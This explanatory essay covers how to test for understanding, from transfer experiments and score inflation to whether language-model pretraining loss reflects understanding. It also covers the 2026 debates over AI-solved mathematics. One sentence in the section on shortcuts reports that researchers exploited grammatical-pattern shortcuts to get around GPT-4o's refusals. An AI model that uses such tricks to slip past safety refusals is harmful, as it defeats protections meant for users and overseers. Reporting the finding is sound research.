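People may also know a principle and not realise that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with a problem about a doctor who has a ray strong enough to destroy a tumour, but at that strength it also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups,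 because a large force would set off mines in the roads. About 30% of those readers solved the tumour problem, and the figure rose to about 75% when they were given a hint that the story might help. So nearly half of the readers could use the story to solve the problem but didn't until they were prompted.

Schwartz observes in *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer* that students who do well on a chapter test and badly elsewhere often remember everything they learned but can't tell which concepts a new situation calls for. A chapter test never requires them to, because the chapter's title shows which concepts to use. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this kind of knowledge inert.

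Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) argues that this is too narrow. If one group memorises names for several pairs of scissors and another studies why each pair has its shape, the second group should be more likely to pick an unfamiliar pair that suits a new job. They might have learned, for example, that a flat lower blade lets a dressmaker rest the scissors on the table. Detterman's definition would count their choice as a failure to transfer, because they didn't repeat an old one. The paper also cites a study of Brazilian bookmakers, who all handled routine bets in much the same way, although those with more schooling were better at working out new kinds. That study is only correlational, and people who stay longer at school may have been more flexible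 to begin with.

Failing a far-transfer test is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks understanding. Before drawing that conclusion, a tester should check whether the person learned the material and whether a hint is enough for them to apply it.

### Solving alone and learning something new

Bransford and Schwartz noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, participants faced the final problem alone, with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and revise it. They call this sequestered problem solving, after the practice of isolating a jury. It is a reasonable test of finished experts, but most education doesn't produce them. Employers expect new graduates to learn the job quickly with the help of manuals and co-workers. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring this ability instead, and called it preparation for future learning.

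Their first illustration is an experiment by Kay Burgess, who asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to write a plan for saving the bald eagle in their state. Both groups failed almost completely. Nobody mentioned, for instance, that a chick fed by people may imprint on them. Burgess then asked what they would want to find out to make a better plan. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what preys on them, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Burgess did not have the students do the research, so it is only an inference that the better questions would have led to better plans.

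In a later experiment, Schwartz and Bransford tested how well college students learned from a lecture after preparing for it in different ways. Some students graphed simplified data from classic experiments on memory and looked for patterns. Others read a chapter about the same experiments and summarized it. On true-false questions about the findings, the students who had made graphs did no better, and on some questions they did worse. Both groups then heard the same lecture and predicted the results of an experiment that was new to them. The students who had made graphs predicted much more accurately. Another group made graphs but didn't hear the lecture, and it did poorly, so graphing had helped by making the lecture more useful.

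The most careful demonstration is an experiment in statistics that Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin published in 2004. High-school students had to learn how to compare scores that come from different distributions. Suppose a student gets 85 in history, where the class average is 75 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) is 5, and 90 in chemistry, where the average is 80 and the standard deviation is 10. The usual way to compare them is

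standardised score = (score − average) ÷ standard deviation

which gives 2 for history and 1 for chemistry. The student is 10 marks above average in both subjects, but the history result is the more exceptional.

Half the students received a set of data and had to invent their own way of making such comparisons. Schwartz and Martin didn't expect them to find the correct one. The other half had the same data, but a teacher showed them a graphical method equivalent to the formula, and they practised it. Everyone later took a test with a difficult problem on standardised scores near the end. In half of the test papers there was also a worked example in the middle, which students had to follow like any other item, and which contained the key to the difficult problem. As Sears and Schwartz, in *Instrumentation In Learning Research*, summarise the results, the four groups did as follows on that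 problem:

| | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher explained a method | low | equally low |
| Students tried to invent one | low | about twice as high as any other group |

An examiner who used only the exam papers without the example would have concluded that the teaching method made no difference. On the papers that included the example, the difference was large. Both groups had the same few lines of help, but only the students who had struggled with the problem earlier could use it.

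Schwartz and Martin argue that trying to invent a measure teaches students which features of the data a good measure has to handle, so they recognise the solution when they see it. But the students who had practised the teacher's method already had a procedure that worked, and they may have learned less from the same page because they saw no reason to study another. In that case, the difference would be in curiosity rather than ability.

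Sears and Schwartz ran a similar comparison with 76 university students who were learning the chi-square formula, which measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones. Some students invented a formula before reading the lesson, while others read the lesson and then applied it to the same problems. The two groups spent about the same time on the material and did about equally well at calculating chi-square and answering questions on how it works. Two final problems introduced a different topic, measuring agreement between two judges, and then required students to adapt the chi-square formula to it. Students who had started by inventing a formula did better on these problems, especially if they had worked in pairs. The finding about pairs needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the 76 students were spread over four conditions.

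LearnLab's *IPL Instructional Principles*, a guide to teaching through invention, includes an objection to this approach from Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark, who hold that direct instruction is always better than leaving students to discover things. They worry mainly that beginners who search for a solution use up the limited attention they need for learning it. This is a good argument against leaving students without an explanation, but everyone in the chi-square experiment got one, and only its timing varied. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, similarly argue from two studies of adolescents learning physics that hearing the procedure before attempting the problems can interfere with learning the underlying structure.

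### When a rising score misleads

*Learning Versus Performance* (2015), by the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, reviews a large body of evidence that success during training is a poor guide to what people retain and can use. One of the clearest examples is a small experiment by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor, in which college students learned formulas for the volumes of four unusual solids, such as a wedge and a half cone. One group practised one solid at a time, and the other did the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the one-at-a-time group got 89% right and the mixed group 60%. On new problems a week later, the one-at-a-time group got 20% right and the mixed group 63%.

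Anyone who chose between the two methods by practice scores would have chosen the wrong one. When ten problems about wedges come in a row, students can apply the wedge formula without looking at the shape. The mixed group had to work out which formula each solid needed, which the final test also required.

Unlike in that experiment, people in many schools are trying to make the scores look good, because officials reward or punish teachers according to their students' results. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, uses the term "score inflation" for a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning. In 1991, he and his colleagues described a clear case in a large American school district. The district had used the same commercial test for several years, and its eight- and nine-year-olds were doing well in mathematics. When it switched to a competing test of the same subject, the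 average immediately fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to roughly its earlier level over the next few years.

To check whether the children had weakened in mathematics and then recovered, Koretz's team gave the old test to a sample of the district's students four years after the schools had stopped using it. The students scored about half a school year below the level earlier classes had reached on that test, even though scores on the new test had risen. Part of the high scores on each test had come from familiarity with that particular test. A mathematics test contains a few dozen questions out of thousands of possible ones, and teachers who see a similar test every year learn which topics come up and in what form.

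### Proofs and papers in 2026

Mathematicians have long treated a solved problem as a kind of test result, but in 2026, after AI systems started solving major open problems, they began to worry about what it still measured. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medalists issued a joint declaration on 11 September, about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems. Terence Tao published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In it, the signatories called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

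They described how solving a famous problem used to serve as a proxy for understanding. Such a problem stayed unsolved until someone had a new idea, so a solution was a sure sign of one. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and connected it to older work, until after some years a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now supply the solution without any person having had the idea, and if the next solution arrives a week later, nobody may find the time to extract the idea from the first. Like the school district's scores, solved problems were a good sign of understanding only while people solved them in the usual way.

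The declaration is about whether people understand the results, and it leaves open whether the AI systems do. Even if a system reached a proof through excellent ideas of its own, the signatories would have the same complaint, because they want mathematicians to have those ideas.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was among those who disagreed, and his reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many people and is too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb. He sees nothing wrong with needing a large group of mathematicians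 to work out what an AI system has produced. But the example also supports the opposing view, because mathematicians have spent decades writing a shorter and more orderly proof of the same theorem, which suggests that they thought a proof nobody could take in still needed work.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has experimental rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies them on the grounds that people can now use AI tools to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own work, and that there would be too many submissions. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, even with a limit of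 five per author.

Every STOC submission must now include a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be a human author who is visible on screen, and the talk should cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, however good the mathematics is.

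The video tests whether an author can explain the result, one of the signs of understanding that philosophers give most weight. The test is fairly weak because the author can rehearse, perhaps from an outline that an AI system wrote, and no one can interrupt to ask what would happen if an assumption were dropped. An oral examination would catch more, but it would be hard to organise for 1,665 papers. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos separate the authors who understand their papers from those who don't.

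### What a transfer test needs

The experiments suggest five rules for anyone who wants to test for understanding, and each guards against a particular mistake.

1. The problems should look unfamiliar to the person taking the test. Whether they do depends on what that person has practised, so the tester has to find out. Judd could tell his two groups apart only because neither had thrown at a target 4 inches down.

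2. The principle that the person learned should be enough to solve them. Burgess's students failed to save the eagles partly because the task needed facts about imprinting that nobody had taught them, and their failure said little about their grasp of biology. It also helps to work out in advance which wrong answer someone without the principle would give, as the designers of the Force Concept Inventory did.

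3. A comparison group should take the same test after different teaching, or none. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem without having read about the general, so a success rate of 30% among readers reflects a gain of only 20 points.

4. Some of the people tested should get a chance to learn during the test, from a hint, a text or a worked example, while others of the same background do without. The tester can then measure how much each group gains from the help. In Schwartz and Martin's experiment, this gain was the only thing that distinguished students who had tried to invent a measure from students who had practised one.

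5. Nobody should be able to prepare for the particular questions. Of the 20 high-school teachers in the Force Concept Inventory study, 18 had not seen the test while they were teaching, and the other two, who had helped to write it, took care not to teach to it. Where coaching has probably already happened, the tester can do what Koretz did and give a second test of the same subject that no one has been preparing for. If the scores drop sharply, some of the original result was due to coaching.

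## The case that accurate prediction brings understanding with it

Students can pass a physics exam with memorised routines because the exam is short and they know roughly what it will cover. Pretraining is a much longer and more varied test, since a language model has to predict text on almost every subject people write about. Some researchers doubt that any collection of routines could do well on that test, and conclude that a good enough predictor must have worked out much of what the text describes.

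### Naming the culprit

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Queloz and Beckmann retell it. A model reads a detective story up to the point where the detective announces who did it, so the next token is the culprit's name. If there are six suspects and the model knows only their names, it gives each one a probability of 1/6, and its surprise is about 2.6 bits. Relying on a convention of the genre, such as the butler being guilty, won't help much, because writers try to mislead readers who expect it. A model that has followed the plot, discounted the lies and worked out who had a motive might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a surprise of 0.15 bits.

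Sutskever applies this to text in general. What people write depends on events, beliefs and intentions, so he calls language use a "projection of the world onto text". Predicting text very well would then require a model of what caused people to write it.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that a system trained on human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Its example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder. Similarly, a detective writer usually knows who did it before writing the clues, while the model has to infer it from them.

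But the essay also grants that GPT models will not learn to factor products of large primes, even though doing so would lower their loss. So the argument must show that the loss rewards an ability and also give some reason to think that training can produce it.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's case rests on an older result from information theory, that a good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model and have both seen the words "I really", and the sender wants to transmit "like chocolate".

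1. They start with the range of numbers from 0 to 1, and the model divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. "Like" has a probability of 0.25, so it gets a quarter of the range, say from 0.25 to 0.5.
3. The model divides that quarter in the same way. "Chocolate" has a probability of 0.5, so it gets half, say from 0.25 to 0.375.
4. The sender transmits the binary digits 010, which pick out exactly that stretch. The receiver runs the same model and reads off the two tokens.

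The message takes 3 bits, the sum of the 2-bit surprise of "like" and the 1-bit surprise of "chocolate". For a long text, the rounding adds at most a couple of bits in total, so the average loss is almost exactly the compressed size divided by the number of tokens. The conversion also works in reverse. A compressor that uses 3 bits for a continuation in effect assigns it a probability of 1/8.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which was designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reached 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures don't include the size of the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the files it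 was compressing.

A fair count includes the model. The total description length is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer whichever model makes the sum smallest.

Take records of the position of Mars on a series of known dates, each to the nearest minute of arc. A full circle has 21,600 minutes of arc, so each position in a table takes 15 bits. The alternative is a law plus corrections. Suppose that Kepler's laws take 4,000 bits to write as a program, that the orbits of the Earth and Mars take another 300 bits, and that the program's predictions are close enough for 3 bits to record each error. The totals in bits are:

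| Observations | Table of positions | Law plus corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 7,300 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 34,300 |

The two descriptions are the same length at about 360 observations. With fewer, the table is shorter, which fits the usual caution about inferring a law from a few cases. With more, the law is shorter, because its 4,300 bits don't grow with the number of observations. Unlike the table, the law also gives a position for nights when nobody looked at the sky.

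Queloz and Beckmann's example of a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand shows a problem with measuring understanding by file size. An entry such as "Mars, 14 degrees 32 minutes" has 27 characters, or 216 bits at 8 bits each. Rewriting 1,000 such entries as 15-bit numbers saves 201,000 bits and requires no knowledge of astronomy. Replacing the numbers with Kepler's laws then saves another 7,700 bits, so by this measure the stenographer has achieved about 26 times as much as Kepler.

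A defender of the argument can reply that the stenographer's abbreviations can't bring the positions much below 15 bits each, so compressing them further requires facts about how planets move. Sutskever's claim was about compressing data "really well", and it is strongest once the easy savings have run out. The reply is good, but it makes the whole argument depend on the last and smallest part of the improvement. Queloz and Beckmann themselves treat compression as a "shadow" of understanding: someone who can predict a thing doesn't need to store it, so understanding produces compression, but other things produce it too.

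### Keeping track of what the text doesn't state

A reader of a detective story suspects several people at once and adjusts those suspicions with each clue. According to a mathematical result, the best possible predictor must behave as though it does the same.

Suppose a dealer has two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time. She tosses one of them, and after each toss there is a 10% chance that she swaps it for the other. An observer sees only heads and tails. Which coin is in use is the hidden state, and the observer's probabilities for it are called a belief state. The best predictions come from updating the belief after every toss:

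1. At the start either coin is equally likely to be in use, so the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.
2. The toss comes up heads. The probability that the biased coin produced it is 0.45 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.643.
3. The dealer may have swapped coins, so the probability that the biased coin is now in use is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1, or about 0.614.
4. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.614 × 0.9 + 0.386 × 0.5, or about 0.746.

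No other set of predictions has a lower average loss, so a predictor with the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions. If the hidden state of a text includes who committed a murder, the same reasoning applies to predicting the culprit's name.

The result is about outputs, which a system could in principle match with a table of every possible sequence of tosses. After 50 tosses, though, the table would need about 10¹⁵ entries, while the belief is a single number. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief inside small networks trained on symbols from a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for this process the correct beliefs form a fractal. When the researchers fitted a linear map from a trained network's internal activity to the triangle,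 the fractal appeared, although the training data had contained only the symbols.

They also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same odds for the next symbol. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but together they determine the third. Beliefs that gave the same odds for the next symbol were still distinct inside the network.

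*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training that scores only the next token can produce features that seem useless for predicting it. Current language models are transformers, networks that build an internal representation at each token and can use the representations of earlier tokens. During training, an error on a later token therefore also changes what the network computes at earlier ones, an effect called pre-caching. Transformers also use the same parameters at every position, so something they learn because it helps at one position appears at others too, which the paper calls circuit sharing.

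In one of their tests, the input was a run of random tokens, followed by tokens drawn from those that had most often come after "A" in the first part. Detecting an "A" in the first part doesn't help predict the next token, which is random. The researchers trained some models with pre-caching blocked, some with circuit sharing blocked and some with both blocked. They then trained probes, which are simple predictors, to detect from each model's internal activity whether the preceding token was "A". The models with both effects blocked encoded this least reliably, and no model without pre-caching learned the task.

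This removes the objection that a next-token predictor looks only one token ahead. But the indirect signal can be weak. Rofin and colleagues cite synthetic tasks on which trained models kept only the information needed to predict the next token. Their account implies that a model will represent details less well when they have no bearing on the next token, as they found with models of the board game Othello. Small networks trained on artificial processes are also an easy case, because the hidden state is simple and every symbol gives some evidence about it.

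### How strongly the loss rewards deep structure

Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on the deep structure of a subject, and that a model which grasps the structure saves 3 bits on each of those tokens, for example by raising the probability of the right one from 1/16 to 1/2. The average loss then falls by

1/1,000 × 3 bits = 0.003 bits per token

If learning the deep structure lowers a model's loss from 1.5 bits per token by 0.003 bits, that is an improvement of 0.2%. If a better grasp of grammar saves half a bit on one token in ten, it lowers the average loss by 0.05 bits, about 17 times as much. A model could therefore have an excellent loss and lack the deep structure entirely.

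The incentive is weaker in Sutskever's example, where naming the culprit saves 2.4 bits once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, or 0.000024 bits per token. That saving alone would hardly be enough to make a model learn to solve murders. But keeping track of who knows what, who wants what and who is lying also helps predict dialogue throughout the novel, as well as court reports and office emails. Training on prediction therefore rewards learning structure that matters across many kinds of text much more than structure that matters in only a few.

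A reduction of 0.003 bits per token comes to 3 billion bits over a trillion tokens, so a model that needed a hundred million bits to represent the structure would still shorten the total description length by 2.9 billion bits.

The reward for learning deep structure, such as a plot, also matters more later in training. At first, nearly every token pushes the parameters towards common words and basic grammar, and a model that mixes up the characters' names can't make use of a plot. Errors in these basics shrink as training goes on. Loss has a floor because no model can remove all the unpredictability in text. Deep structure accounts for 1% of the remaining possible improvement when a model's loss is 0.3 bits above that floor, and 10% when it is 0.03 bits above. A developer who stops once the loss curve looks nearly flat may stop just before this kind of learning becomes worthwhile.

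### What happened to ability as loss fell

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, who released them, argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding advances in AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

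The figures use natural logarithms, so the two rates are about 0.03 and 0.23 bits a year. The 0.003 bits in the calculation above would be about five weeks of progress at the slower rate and five days at the faster one. This compares only scale, since the calculation was about text in general and the data are about code. Still, while the loss moved by fractions of a bit over these years, the models' abilities changed enormously, and they came to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Lorica observes that improvements in loss have gone along with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Held-out code is also a fairer test than familiar web text, because a model can do well on it only by using patterns that carry over to programs it hasn't seen.

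Accurate prediction is less closely tied to understanding than it first appears. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning models and other training after pretraining. He also relays concerns that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

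According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in early 2026, but neither METR's own index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a matching jump in capability. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, which can raise a model's scores without changing its loss. Techkoll also reports Kaplan's statement that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability and barely affected loss. A forum commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the loss fell suddenly because two years of delayed pretraining research arrived at once.

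*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the most useful estimate of how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On those figures, roughly half of the progress was independent of better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

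Defenders of the argument can accept all this and say that pretraining had already supplied the understanding, which later training only brought out. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. But the numbers would be the same if reinforcement learning had taught the models something new. They would also be the same if the models had picked up thousands of separate skills with little to connect them, because a capability index counts correct answers regardless of how a model reached them. The figures also don't show which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted where on the scale each capability would appear.

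### From the best possible predictor to a trained one

The compression argument compares total description lengths, but ordinary training lowers only one of the two terms, L(D|M), which the loss measures. Developers fix the number of parameters before training begins. Chinchilla's parameters take up more than a trillion bits, enough to store tens of millions of the 15,000-bit tables of Mars. Any pressure against storing such tables has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty on the parameters or the network's design.

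The best defense of the argument is that a model usually sees most of its training text only once. Its loss on a new passage depends on what it learned before reading it, so storing the passage afterwards doesn't lower that loss. This also suggests a different way to count the model's size. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network to compress the first batch of text, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that batch before repeating the process with the next. The sender never has to send the parameters. The total message is the training program, which is short, plus the loss summed over all of training. By this count, even an enormous network can be a very compact description of the text.

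However, training does not minimise that sum, because each step lowers the loss on the current batch regardless of the effect on the total. Developers lower the total when they choose designs that learn faster, so some of the pressure towards compact descriptions comes from their choices. This pressure weakens when the same material appears many times in the data, because storing it lowers the loss each time it recurs.

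Another problem is that the compression argument and the coin example describe a predictor with the lowest achievable total or loss, and developers stop training well before that point. Two models' losses can be within 0.003 bits of each other when one model has learned the deep structure and the other has learned many approximations. A model that relies on approximations may also gain nothing from small steps towards the underlying law, if a partly learned law predicts worse than the approximations do. In experiments with simulated planetary orbits, for example, researchers have trained very accurate predictors that didn't rely on Newton's law of gravitation.

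Getting closer to the optimum would not necessarily make a model simpler. Suppose that allowing for the pull of Jupiter and the other planets adds 5,000 bits to the program for Mars and saves 1 bit per observation. With 1,000 observations, the total rises from 7,300 bits to 11,300, so the addition isn't worth making. With 10,000 observations, it falls from 34,300 to 29,300. With more data, more exceptions and small corrections reduce the total, and a language model trains on trillions of tokens.

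This fits Queloz and Beckmann's expectation that training for prediction alone leads to opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate. A model trained this way might predict the planets' motions better than any astronomer but contain nothing an astronomer could write down as a law.

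## The case that understanding has to be targeted

Some researchers think developers who want a model to understand the planets, and not only predict them, have to aim for understanding. They would choose data, rewards or a design that kept the model from succeeding with memorised answers and approximations.

This view can allow that language models understand some subjects. Its central claim is that developers can't rely on training to produce understanding unless they target it. Understanding is only one way to get a good score, and often not the easiest. Some facts about the world don't affect the score, so more training on the same cases won't teach them.

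### Who holds the view now

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

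LeCun makes an exception for mathematics, so the theorems that AI systems have recently proved don't count against him. His comparison with a teenager is less convincing, because a teenager has watched the physical world for some 16 years before the first driving lesson. LeCun would agree, which is why he wants to train models on video. The Financial News (2025) reported his prediction that language models would be obsolete within five years. About four of those years are left, and so far the strongest models are still language models.

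LeCun accepts prediction as a way to train models but objects to what they predict. In an interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he described the hope that a system trained through prediction will come to understand the structure of its data. In the design he favours, a network turns the visible and missing parts of a video into short internal descriptions, and learns to predict one description from the other. It can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

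The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) states the targeted view more directly, arguing that for models of the physical world, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can produce skill at any known task with enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. In talks in 2025, he credited recent progress on his puzzles to methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem, rather than to larger pretraining runs.

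Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a different concern. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals. Her doubt is about the evidence and doesn't commit her to a view of how developers should train models. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and got food for the right ones. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number, and that he couldn't answer correctly if the questioner didn't know the answer.

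### Shortcuts

The owner's rewards depended only on the number of taps, so they taught Hans to watch people as easily as they would have taught him to add. Training a neural network has the same weakness. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and about 1% of those from the other system. The network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from.

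Accuracy here is the chance that the network would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two original hospital systems and 0.815 on images from a third hospital. A rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital system alone would have scored 0.861 on images from the original two systems. The third hospital may have differed in other ways, so this shortcut may not explain the whole drop, but nothing in the training objective penalized the network for using it.

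Language models also learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues found that models learn to associate grammatical patterns with topics. A model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar pattern. A charitable person might guess the same, so it is more telling that the models became less accurate on sensible questions whose grammar they had learned to associate with a different topic. The researchers found signs of the problem in GPT-4o and could use it to get around the model's refusals.

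Training on larger and more varied data exposes only the shortcuts that sometimes fail in that data, because a shortcut that always works there doesn't raise the loss. This limits the reply, open to defenders of prediction, that more data will solve the problem.

### When observations can't settle the cause

Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 30 who exercise and are cheerful, 10 who exercise and aren't, 20 who are cheerful but don't exercise, and 40 who do neither. Let X be exercise and Y be cheerfulness. Exercise may cheer people up, in which case a model of the data needs three numbers:

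P(X) = 40%, P(Y given X) = 75%, P(Y given not X) = 33%

Or cheerful people may be more inclined to exercise:

P(Y) = 50%, P(X given Y) = 60%, P(X given not Y) = 20%

Both sets of numbers reproduce the survey exactly. For instance, 40% × 75% and 50% × 60% both give the 30 people who exercise and are cheerful. A predictor based on either set has a loss of about 1.85 bits per person, the lowest possible.

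The two differ when somebody sets X directly, say by getting all 100 people to exercise. Statisticians write this as do(X). *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the standard rule for calculating the result, which is to drop the probability that used to determine X and keep the others. If exercise causes cheerfulness, the 75% still applies. If cheerfulness causes exercise, people's moods don't change, and 50% are still cheerful.

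| Share who are cheerful | If exercise causes cheerfulness | If cheerfulness causes exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who already exercise | 75% | 75% |
| If everyone is made to exercise | 75% | 50% |
| If nobody is allowed to exercise | 33% | 50% |

Surveying a million people would make the top row more precise but wouldn't show which column is right. A third factor, such as good health, could also produce the whole pattern. Richens and Everitt note that survey probabilities alone don't determine the direction of cause unless the process that produced the data meets some further assumption, and nothing guarantees that a model's data will meet it.

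The best reply is that text reports experiments as well as surveys, including experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to exercise. Suppose exercise causes cheerfulness, and 75% of the assigned group is cheerful. A model that expects 75% then has an average surprise of 0.81 bits per participant, against 1 bit for a model that expects 50%. Next-token prediction can therefore reward knowledge of causes when the text includes such results. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) also showed that an agent trained only on records of other agents' experiments can learn a general strategy for experimenting, and can use it on new causal structures if it is then allowed to act.

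Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that even ordinary text provides some of the information an experiment would. A scientist varies one condition at a time to see what difference it makes. A language model is trained on the same words in an enormous range of contexts, and learns which changes in context affect the next token. But the writers chose those contexts. If cheerful people write more about their exercise, that pattern will be in the text whether exercise makes people cheerful or cheerfulness makes them exercise. Pietsch himself says that the structure a model finds in text represents relations in the world only if the training data are suitable.

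The reply works best for questions that somebody has tested and written about. For other questions, the model has to infer the answer from causes it has already learned, as people do, or run an experiment.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through a cable on the seabed. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen an island, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

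The octopus, posing as B, can handle small talk with A. When A announces a new coconut catapult, it can reply with praise that B once used for something else. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from words can't learn this relation, because it has access to only one side of it.

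Language models now give sensible advice about bears. This weakens the octopus story more than the argument, because a defender can say that the models have read what people wrote about bears, while the octopus had only two islanders' chat. But if so, the octopus may have failed because it had read too little, and it might have saved A's life if the cable it tapped had also carried survival manuals.

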